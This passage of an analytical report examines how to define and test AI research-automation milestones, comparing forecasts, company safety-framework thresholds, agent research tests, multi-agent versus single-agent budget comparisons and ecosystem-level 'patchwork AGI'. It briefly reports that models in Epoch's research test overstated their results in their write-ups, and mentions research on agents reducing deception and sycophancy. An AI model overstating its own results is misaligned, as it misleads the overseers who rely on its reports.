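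In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's summer update includes a calculation that gives nearly the same answer. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made coders at AI companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. He assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

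That calculation starts with the speed-up of people working with AI and ends with an automated coder that works without them. If a few coding tasks prove much harder to automate than the rest, people could become 20 times as fast and still be needed.

### OpenAI's research intern and researcher

OpenAI's goals don't specify a number of copies. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman said in October 2025 that it was plausible OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

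OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the intern goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. The definition describes one system, but much of the evidence in the post is about the combined work of many agents. In mid-August, agents ran for 24.8 hours (3.1 eight-hour days) for every day that a person in the research organisation worked, equivalent to about one agent per person running day and night. The superhuman coder would need 30 agents per engineer, all of them far faster than people.

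OpenAI's goal of an AI research intern doesn't include a limit on what the intern may cost to run. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) mentions a plan to run it on hundreds of thousands of chips, which could mean one very expensive intern or many cheap ones. OpenAI does report that in August its median researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices it charges customers, and that the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

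People still direct the intern. They set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Over the previous six months, they had also stepped in to help at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises newer figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved inference (running trained models).

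The claim to have an intern is reasonable under OpenAI's own definition, which allows direction and sets no success rate. The system would probably not meet a definition that required it to finish most tasks of a few days without help.

The 2028 goal leaves the human role less clear. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision". *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. Both descriptions could fit a system that runs a project alone after a person has chosen it. Anyone betting on the goal would need to know whether a system that meets weekly with a supervisor would count.

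One way to settle this is to list the work that people may keep. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The tasks fall into six groups: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into these groups and found that every group grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the work. An autonomy condition could allow people to do only the deciding.

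### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Safety frameworks treat research automation as a danger because a company whose AI improves itself may not have enough time to test each new version. Companies revise these frameworks often, and the wording here is from the 2025 versions.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same total cost as the team. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google lists both levels as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. FutureSearch gives about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027.

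Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" level, full automation of AI research, by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

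| Milestone | Unit | Budget clause | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast as the best one | 5% of the company's computing | Choose the experiments |
| Automated coder | Any number of agents that together replace all coders | 5% | Choose and interpret experiments |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Any number of agents that replace coders and researchers | 5% for coding, 1% for research taste | No research |
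| OpenAI's research intern | A system | None | Define tasks, direct the work, judge the results |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | A system | None | Supervise |
| Google DeepMind's automation level | Whatever can replace any one team | About the cost of the team | Everything outside that team's work |
| OpenAI's "High" level | A model in use by the whole research staff | None | All research, with an assistant each |
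| Anthropic's entry-level researcher | AI in place of one junior employee | None | All senior work |

A strict budget clause can make a safety threshold trigger too late. A model that could replace a Google research team at ten times the team's cost wouldn't reach the automation level, although Google could afford to run it for a project it considered urgent. The model would reach the acceleration level, but only after the speed-up had begun.

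### Tests on real research

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Most tests of AI's research ability use narrow tasks whose answers a program can check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents' progress on these tasks has led people to speculate that AI will soon automate its own development. The next two tests come closer to real research, though neither involves a company-sized workforce.

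*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its past mistakes. The models had never seen this method, and each could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chips. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

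The unit tested was one model with a harness and a research budget. These agents couldn't match one good paper with that budget. The result doesn't show that they are 15% as good as a human researcher, because Epoch compared them with a method that had worked, and most ideas human researchers try don't work. It also doesn't show what 30,000 agents could find if they shared their failures.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) needed a way to grade research that has no right answer. They gave agents the central questions of two strong, unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had each paper's own authors judge the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each question. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors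 rejected both results.

People wrote the questions and graded the answers, and the agents did everything in between. The agents had enough skill for the engineering but not for the research, which supports the AI Futures Project's decision to treat coding and research taste as separate milestones. But two questions are a small sample, and six days is far less time than researchers usually spend on a paper.

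**Alignment failures at Anthropic.** Agents did much better in an August 2026 test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents do alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended. The agents reduced ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

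### Whether many mediocre copies equal one excellent researcher

One could object that none of these workforces would do what an excellent researcher does, however many copies they had. Ngo's comparison of one large brain with two ordinary ones supports this. So does the fact that a company can only run as many large experiments as it has chips for, which means a bigger staff produces more proposals but not more of those experiments.

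The AI Futures Project estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher does. If a company has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a month, and a median researcher's choices lead to five useful results, a top researcher's choices would lead to about twenty. A thousand copies of the median researcher would still have only 100 experiments, so they would also get about five useful results unless they chose better as a group than each would alone.

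Long attempts by AI models at the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, also support the objection. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes deep contributions to the contest from shallow ones. Muon, a human invention that cut the training time by 21%, was a deep one. In 2026 the company Prime Intellect let several models work on the problem for days without internet access. None invented a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something in the published literature. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the others because they chose better experiments, carried them out more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. Weaker models didn't close the gap by working for more days.

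Defenders of workforce definitions can reply that the copies don't have to be mediocre. A superhuman coder must be able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, and a superhuman AI researcher must match the research taste of the best researcher. If the agents meet these conditions, the only open question is how many the company can afford. Models' research taste may also be improving. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

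A second reply is that large numbers help when results are easy to check. If one attempt in a thousand produces a better piece of code and a test can identify it in seconds, 30,000 attempts will produce about thirty improvements. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company with far more labour than before could also choose research that needs fewer large experiments.

These replies are convincing for coding and for research with a reliable score, but much weaker for questions like those Kirgis and colleagues set. A hundred copies of their agent would have produced a hundred answers, and choosing among them would have taken good judgement. If the copies lack that judgement, a person has to choose, and a milestone reached this way is not fully automated research.

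A definition should specify the quality of each copy's work as well as the number of copies. Otherwise, a company could reach a milestone such as "ten thousand agents doing research" just by buying more chips and running agents that fill a queue with weak experiments.

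## Testing whether a group does more than one agent

A company that runs a thousand agents on a problem spends far more on computing than it would on one agent. If the thousand succeed where one failed, the extra computing may explain the whole difference. To find out whether working as a group helped, a tester has to give a single agent the same computing budget.

### The equal-budget test

Suppose ten agents working together find a bug in a large program and write 5 million tokens along the way. The tester gives the same model 5 million tokens in two simpler arrangements:

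- *A longer run*: one agent works alone until it solves the problem or has used all 5 million.
- *Independent tries*: ten agents work without any contact, each with half a million tokens, and the tester keeps the best answer.

The tester needs to compare the group with both one long run by a single agent and several separate attempts, because one agent often can't make use of a large budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested models on questions that require linking several facts, with a limit on reasoning tokens. A single agent answered 41.8% correctly on average with a limit of 1,000 tokens and 42.6% with 10,000. A group could beat a single agent that has stopped improving and still do no better than ten separate attempts by that agent.

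The tester also has to choose what to hold equal between the group and the single agent. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found in a pilot that a customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, reading would cost about 11 times as much as writing, before any discount for repeated text. Every member of a group has to read its own instructions, so a group can write no more than a single agent does and still cost much more. Yang and Shi counted only the tokens written, which favors groups. For a milestone about jobs, the tester should count money spent.

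### The arithmetic of independent tries

If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if an agent succeeds on 2% of tries, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A group of 100 cooperating agents that solved 80% of such tasks would therefore have done worse than 100 agents that never communicated.

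**Shared failures.** A success rate of 2% is usually an average over many tasks, and copies of one model tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose the model can solve only a share s of the tasks, and that a try on one of those succeeds with probability p/s. The chance that n tries solve a task picked at random is then

s × (1 − (1 − p/s)ⁿ)

| Share of tasks the model can ever solve | Success of one try on those tasks | Success of one try on all tasks | Success of 100 tries on all tasks |
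|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2% | 87% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| 4% | 50% | 2% | 4% |

Someone who has seen only one try per task can't tell the three models apart. In Tran and Kiela's data, failures coincide more often than chance would predict. On 1,175 questions, a single agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 786, and a group that worked through the steps in sequence was wrong on 838. If the failures were unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 561 questions, but both were wrong on 714. They usually gave different wrong answers, so the likely cause is that some questions were too hard for the model, rather than a shared misconception.

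**Nobody can tell which try succeeded.** The formula counts a task as solved if one try in a hundred is right, but somebody still has to pick that one. Someone who picks at random is right 2% of the time. Suppose instead that a checker accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.02 and f = 10%, that is only 17%. A majority vote wouldn't help either, because a hundred tries produce about two right answers, and any wrong answer that three copies give would get more votes. The group reaches the full 87% only if f is close to zero, as it is when a computer can check the answer.

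### Controlled comparisons

The broadest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group: independent copies, workers under a coordinator, peers who debate, and a hybrid of the last two. Prompts and tools were the same in every arrangement, and trials had about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average.

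| Kind of task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a group, from worst kind to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative. In finance, the best group raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, an 81% increase. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of group was −0.3%.

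Kim and colleagues read the records of the runs to see why the results for finance and planning differed so much. A question about a company's finances splits into independent parts, so one agent read the regulatory news, another read the company's filings and a third looked at its operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the grid and crafting it. A group used one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see and a third to do the crafting, and it used up its budget on messages.

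The independent copies succeeded 37.0% of the time overall, compared with 46.6% for one agent. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because each copy had fewer steps to work with and the software joined the copies' answers together without comparing them to find the right one.

Yang and Shi point out that the budgets in this study were only loosely equal. Groups with a coordinator averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. Kim and colleagues don't describe a limit on each trial. In their results, groups with a coordinator succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra computing.

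Groups have done worse where researchers controlled the budget more tightly. In Tran and Kiela's tests, the single agent was the best arrangement, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. They also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that one agent has in front of it, and M a message that an agent writes on the basis of C. Information theory guarantees that

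I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more about the answer than the material it summarises, so passing summaries between agents can only lose information.

That argument assumes the single agent makes perfect use of C, and real models don't. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random words, the group did better than the single agent. The argument also doesn't cover agents that look up different documents, because their messages then contain information the single agent never saw. This would fit the gain in finance.

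*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that automatically design teams of agents against a simple baseline, in which one model makes five attempts and a majority vote picks the answer. The baseline usually won, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The exception was a set of very hard maths questions, on which teams built from the two strongest models did better.

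Jwalapuram and colleagues then made a task that ought to suit a team. The system gets long tables of share prices and has to work out when each of several investors would reach a profit target. The automatically designed teams again did worse than the vote. But a team the researchers designed themselves, in which ordinary code assigned the work and compared the results, beat the vote with every model they tried except GPT-4o, the oldest. So a poor result for one team is weak evidence against teams in general.

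*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a three-role team with a single agent using the same number of model calls. The team scored 1.5 points higher, a gap that chance would often produce (p = 0.80). When the team had two to three times as much computing, the two tied at 73.9%.

Yang and Shi's test is the strictest. They published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations in which a simulated customer contacted an airline, a shop or a phone company. In the group, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another alone had access to the records, and a third advised on company policy. The three shared a token allowance for each conversation of about four times what a single agent typically used.

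Yang and Shi's group did 28 points worse than the single agent on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44 points worse. Without any limit, the group at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues had suggested that groups help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, but in the two cases clearly below 45%, the group did 13 and 22 points worse. The group had a flaw, though. Its planner couldn't see the tool definitions, and only a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written.

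#### Anthropic's research system

The best-known result in favour of groups comes from Anthropic's June 2025 description of the system behind Claude's research feature. A group of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 agents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, had been sceptical of such systems but changed his mind after reading the description.

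Anthropic's account of its multi-agent research system is weak evidence that the grouping itself helped. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Tran and Kiela cite the account as evidence that much of the advantage of groups comes from using more computing. Research also splits easily, since ten agents can read ten websites at once.

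#### A mathematical argument for specialists

Liao and colleagues prove that a set of specialists, each trained on one kind of task, needs far fewer training examples than one model trained on everything. The proof assumes a router that sends each task to the right specialist with almost no errors. The result seems to conflict with the experiments above, but it compares the resources needed for training, whereas the experiments compare the resources needed to run a model that already exists. The proof doesn't apply to a thousand copies of Claude, because they have all had the same training.

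### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Kim and colleagues tested groups of at most nine agents and found that the number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the group's size, so doubling a group would more than triple its turns. Much larger groups have still finished very large projects in formal mathematics, where the work is unusually easy to divide.

Mathematicians formalize a proof by rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. A big theorem becomes thousands of small statements. An agent can prove one statement while other agents are still working on the ones it relies on, and Lean checks each proof, so nobody has to judge whether it is correct.

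Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked version, written by dozens of Claude agents in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents followed a known proof, so the mathematics wasn't new. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to produce a computer-checked proof of the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalization can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

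One researcher, Tianyi Peng, ran the project and occasionally told the agents what to do first. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts contributed only about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof. The agents succeeded after Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It maps all the statements and how they depend on each other, so an agent can see what to prove next and search for results to reuse. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, describes it as a single tree on which people and agents can work in parallel.

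The project may have avoided the growth in turns that Kim and colleagues measured because its agents left their results in a shared place and didn't have to message one another. This arrangement also fits the observation in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers.

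In October, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the finite structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), lists 31 contributors and shows the initial blueprint they gave the agents. They also found a problem in one published argument and had to take another route.

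Neither announcement compares the group with a single agent on the same budget. Each shows that a particular combination of people, software and computing could do the job once. The nearest thing to a control is the failed attempts at Fermat, in which agents worked as a group without Prove2Me. That comparison suggests that the platform helped, though Peng had also learned from the failures by then, and it doesn't test whether using more agents helped.

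Testing one agent on the whole Fermat project with the same token budget as the group would take too long. The group wrote about six billion tokens, and one agent writing 100 tokens a second (an assumed speed) would need almost two years to write as many. The group deserves credit for finishing in 11 days, but nobody knows whether one agent would eventually have finished too. It might have lost track of the project, as the early groups did, or it might have worked through the map one statement at a time.

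The group used six billion tokens on 29,500 theorems, or about 200,000 per theorem. A smaller test could give one agent the map and 60 million tokens to prove 300 theorems picked at random, which would take about a week. This would show whether one agent can do the proving with as few tokens per theorem as the group, but not whether it could have drawn the map.

The speed of a group is easier to measure. By August 2026, FormaTheoria, a system built by a team led from Tsinghua University, had formalized four major theorems on the way to the same classification. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the system worked 4.2 times as fast when it ran independent parts at the same time as when it didn't.

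Comparing two large projects is less informative. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents on an early version of that model reproduced the Fermat proof. According to Anthropic's launch post for the model, this took 30 hours. That is about nine times as fast as the original run. But the later run had a newer model, many more agents and different tools (general ones and a shared database), so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the speedup.

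### When to credit the group, the model or the budget

As an invented example, suppose a company announces that fifty agents together found 60% of the security flaws in a test set of 200.

| Arrangement | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Previous model, one try | 5% |
| New model, one try | 20% |
| New model, one run with 50 times the tokens | 35% |
| New model, 50 independent tries and a program that confirms real flaws | 58% |
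| New model, 50 agents working together on the same total tokens | 60% |

The judge should credit the new model with the rise from 5% to 20%, because nothing else changed. The rise from 20% to 58% is due to the budget, together with a program that can recognise a right answer. The group accounts for at most 2 points, or four flaws out of 200, a difference chance could easily produce. These shares are approximate, because fifty tries might have helped the previous model by a different amount.

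If the company had compared its group only with the single long run, it would have reported a 25-point gain from teamwork. A judge of such a claim should also ask for the independent tries, and for several runs of each arrangement. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which draws on more than 18,000 runs of scientific tasks, attributes about 54% of the variation in scores to differences between runs with the same set-up.

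The judge should credit the group if it beats both alternatives by a clear margin over repeated runs. A deadline can also justify crediting the group, but only if the task is too long for any single attempt to finish in time, as with Fermat. Otherwise, fifty independent attempts finish as quickly as fifty cooperating agents.

Often the company has published only the group's result. The judge can still accept that the group reached a milestone if the milestone allows any number of agents, as do the definitions of automated research that count a whole workforce. The judge should credit the whole configured system with its budget, for example "dozens of Claude agents using Prove2Me, with six billion tokens and one researcher". Without a single-agent result for comparison, the judge should not accept the group's result as evidence that groups can do what single agents can't.

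The distinction also matters for forecasts. If the budget made the difference, anyone else with access to the same model can reach the milestone as soon as they are willing to pay, and a richer company could have reached it earlier. If the model made the difference, competitors have to wait until they have an equally good one.

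## Counting an ecosystem with no single operator

A judge could credit the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to a named system, because Anthropic ran all the agents. An ecosystem has no single operator, yet some researchers expect general ability to appear first in an ecosystem. If they are right, AI systems together could do nearly everything that people do at a desk while each system still failed at much of it. A judge would then have no single product to test.

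### Drexler's AI services

Drexler developed this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), when most AI products did one thing, such as translating text or recognising images. He started from tasks and asked what could perform each of them, while many writers on AI risk pictured advanced AI as one mind with its own goals. He proposed *Comprehensive AI Services*, a large collection of AI systems that each do a limited job and then stop. A translation service might have extensive knowledge of history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the text it was given.

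The collection is comprehensive because some of its services build new services. Drexler compares possible tasks to a floor and services to tiles, with larger tiles for broader services. If no tile covers a task, a slower service trains a new model for it. If that fails, a research service looks for a new method.

Matching tasks to services is a technical problem, and Drexler suggests a solution. Engineers train a neural network to turn each task and each service into a list of numbers, so that a task ends up close to the services that can do it. For a task t and a service s, a common measure of closeness is

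cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and usually about 0 if they are unrelated. Even then, software could find the 100 closest matches among more than ten million lists in milliseconds.

Drexler argues that such a collection of services, if well integrated, is general AI. Merging the daily work of organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations into one system would bring little benefit, because they share little knowledge. The unit to judge is therefore the whole collection, including the services that build other services. To test it, a judge could set a task that no existing service can do and time how long the collection takes to produce one that can. That might take a week of training, in which case a milestone with a one-hour limit would exclude the collection.

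Drexler also expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because good strategy depends more on quality than on speed. A milestone that allows people no role might therefore never arrive, even if services could do all the work.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, build on Drexler's idea. These Google DeepMind researchers use *patchwork AGI* for general ability that arises in a network of agents, none of them general by itself. They argue that it is plausible enough for safety researchers to prepare for. It could develop as follows:

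1. *Agents specialise.* The strongest models cost too much for most tasks, so companies buy cheaper agents that are good enough for one kind of work. Harnesses add to this, because a harness that makes an agent follow a lawyer's routine may make it worse at everything else.
2. *Agents pass tasks on.* An agent that lacks a skill sends the task to one that has it, or splits the task among several.
3. *Protocols connect strangers.* The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a standard way to use outside tools, and Agent2Agent lets them delegate to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as better agents.
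4. *Markets replace the coordinator.* Agents can find one another in directories and buy the skills they lack, so the network may not need a central program to assign the work.
5. *Coordination gets cheaper.* If connecting two agents costs €2,000 of an engineer's time and saves €1 per task, it pays off after 2,000 tasks. If the cost falls to €2, it pays off after two, and companies connect agents for jobs that come up twice a year.

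Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the second step with a financial report. Agent A asks agent B to find news and company filings, agent C extracts the figures, agent D runs the analysis in code, and A writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone. The example favours their view, since financial analysis was the only kind of task where Kim and colleagues' groups of agents clearly beat a single agent. If one bank runs all four agents, they form a multi-agent system that a judge can test like any other. They become part of an ecosystem only if B, C and D belong to other companies.

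The change could be gradual or sudden. A new program that distributes work better could make a network general even if none of its members had improved, so the network would reach the milestone on a day when no company released a model.

Diversity is another argument for many systems. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) compares an ecosystem to science, where separate groups can pursue ideas that a cautious manager would stop. A network of agents that all run on the same model would have less of this advantage.

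*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human intelligence is largely a stock of specialised expertise, such as Garry Kasparov's knowledge of chess positions. If people count as intelligent on that basis, so should an "archipelago of experts" made of AI systems, and this kind of AGI may already be emerging. On that view, a judge can't wait for one system to show general ability, because no single part of the archipelago would have it.

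Specialists may need to be fairly good before they can form such a network. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models mathematically how agents settle into different roles, and applies the model to this hypothesis. It concludes that "crude agents sustain a coder and a reviewer, not an organization". This result comes from the model, not from observing real agents, but it suggests that connecting a million weak agents would not be enough.

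### Liao and colleagues on the average trap

Liao and colleagues, whose proof about specialists concerns the cost of training, also expect any single model to fall behind because of what they call the *average trap*. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, θ, and two equally common tasks. Its error is θ² on the first task and 9(θ − 1)² on the second. One specialist would set θ to 0 and the other to 1, and neither would make any errors. A single model has to use one value for both tasks. Its average error is lowest at θ = 0.9, which favours the second task because errors grow faster there. The error is then 0.81 on the first task and 0.09 on the second.

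Real models have billions of adjustable numbers and can often find values that suit both tasks. Liao and colleagues next assume a model large enough to fit all its training data. Such a model has much less need to compromise. They also assume that the single model learns without using structure in its tasks, while each specialist gets a task already separated from the others. The large advantage they attribute to specialists depends on this difference.

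More specialists also make routing harder. Liao and colleagues estimate that the error rate of a neural-network router grows in proportion to √(K/N), where K is the number of specialists and N is the number of examples used to train the router. Going from 10 specialists to 1,000 without more examples would make the error rate ten times as high. They therefore expect an intermediate number of specialists to work best. But the term in their formula that should shrink to show the benefit of adding specialists grows with K as written. It shrinks only if a finer division also makes each specialist's problem simpler.

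Liao and colleagues answer the objection that groups of agents often fail by saying that most current systems are badly designed, with fixed sequences of steps based on people's guesses. That is a fair defence of a group with a designer, but it doesn't apply to an ecosystem, which has no designer.

### The case for one general model

Critics of Drexler argued early on that a general model would absorb the specialists' skills. In his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah accepted that services would come first, since structured systems need less computing. But single networks trained on a whole task had repeatedly beaten systems assembled from parts, first in computer vision and then in language, so he expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one. In the discussion below the summary, Wei Dai added that an AI able to judge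 how new technologies would disrupt society might need general reasoning, and that such an AI could replace many of the narrow services.

Large language models have since confirmed much of this. One model can translate a contract, write code and explain a medical test, tasks Drexler had expected separate systems to do. Companies still adapt models to particular jobs, but they usually start from a general model.

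Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) gives two further reasons. People use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services need those faculties, it is more efficient to put them in one system. Many tasks also don't divide neatly. To write the comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it, and saw no way to split that work between an understanding service and an essay-writing service.

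Even when a task does divide, dividing it carries what Kim and colleagues call a "coordination tax", the information lost in messages between agents. Two studies from 2026 suggest that one agent can often do without the others:

- *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to turn a group into one agent with a library of skills, which are instructions that the agent selects when it needs them. The agent came close to the group's performance with far fewer tokens. It got worse at choosing once the library was too large, especially if the skills were similar, and sorting the skills into a hierarchy helped.
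- *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares one agent with a pair, a planner and an executor, on business software. The pair did modestly better with weaker models, but the single agent was competitive on every platform and consistently more cost-efficient. The likely explanation is that a second agent mostly makes up for the limits of the model.

Both studies concern agents that one operator could merge. They don't show that one agent could replace the separate agents of a hospital, an insurer and a pharmacy, because no company has access to all three organizations' records.

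The strongest objection is that the members of the network may already be general. The hypothesis requires agents that fall short of AGI, but if each member could do most of the others' work, then "patchwork" describes only who owns the agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this case, in which many AGIs form collectives such as fully automated companies, as a possible route to superintelligence. Ngo's collective AGI also fits this case. Here the first general member reaches the milestone before the network forms.

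A judge can test which description fits by replacing each specialist with the same general model, giving that model the specialist's tools and permissions, and running the tasks again. If the network works as well as before, its members differ only in what they can access. If it does much worse, the specialists had skills that the general model lacked, and "patchwork" fits.

The critics are probably right about where AI is heading, but that doesn't settle what comes first. Ngo agreed with Drexler that services would probably replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before any one system could do nearly all mental work. If so, a milestone that allows an ecosystem would be reached earlier than one that requires a unified system. Tomašev and colleagues argued their case by noting that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By September 2026, OpenAI's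 agents were completing some research tasks that would take several days, so the gap for an ecosystem to fill has narrowed.

### Signs that an ecosystem has reached a milestone

Tomašev and colleagues concede that patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival". A company can test a new model before release and publish a dated score, but an ecosystem has no release.

An ecosystem also contains human firms, which makes it too easy to credit with reaching a milestone. Drexler points out that organisations, not individuals, have today's superhuman abilities. Even before AI, a network of companies could design and build a jet engine, which no engineer could do alone. If "the ecosystem" includes these companies and their staff, it reached most milestones decades ago.

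Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that gives people narrow jobs, such as a physical repair, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinate the work, though they consider this a weaker form of patchwork AGI. An agent that hires an electrician to replace a fuse would pass this test, but ten agents carrying out a factory manager's plan would not.

The table compares five possible signs that a network without people directing it has become general. The first and the last two are close to proposals by Tomašev and colleagues.

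| Sign | What it could show | Main weakness | Public data in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed from start to finish without people | Ability | Every owner would have to share its records | Payment records don't show whether anyone finished a task |
| Share of transactions that are between agents | Agents deal with one another | A million price checks need little ability | Large counts, mostly not independent |
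| Number of registered agents | Supply | Many may be idle | 386,665 identities |
| Groups of agents that keep working together | A lasting network | One owner may control the whole group | Payment patterns, but mostly around single operators |
| Hardest task that any group can do | Ability | The tester has to find the best group | Tests of groups under one operator |

The first sign is the best because it measures what the milestone is about. The second is the easiest to count, but its data show how misleading that count can be.

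#### Payments between agents

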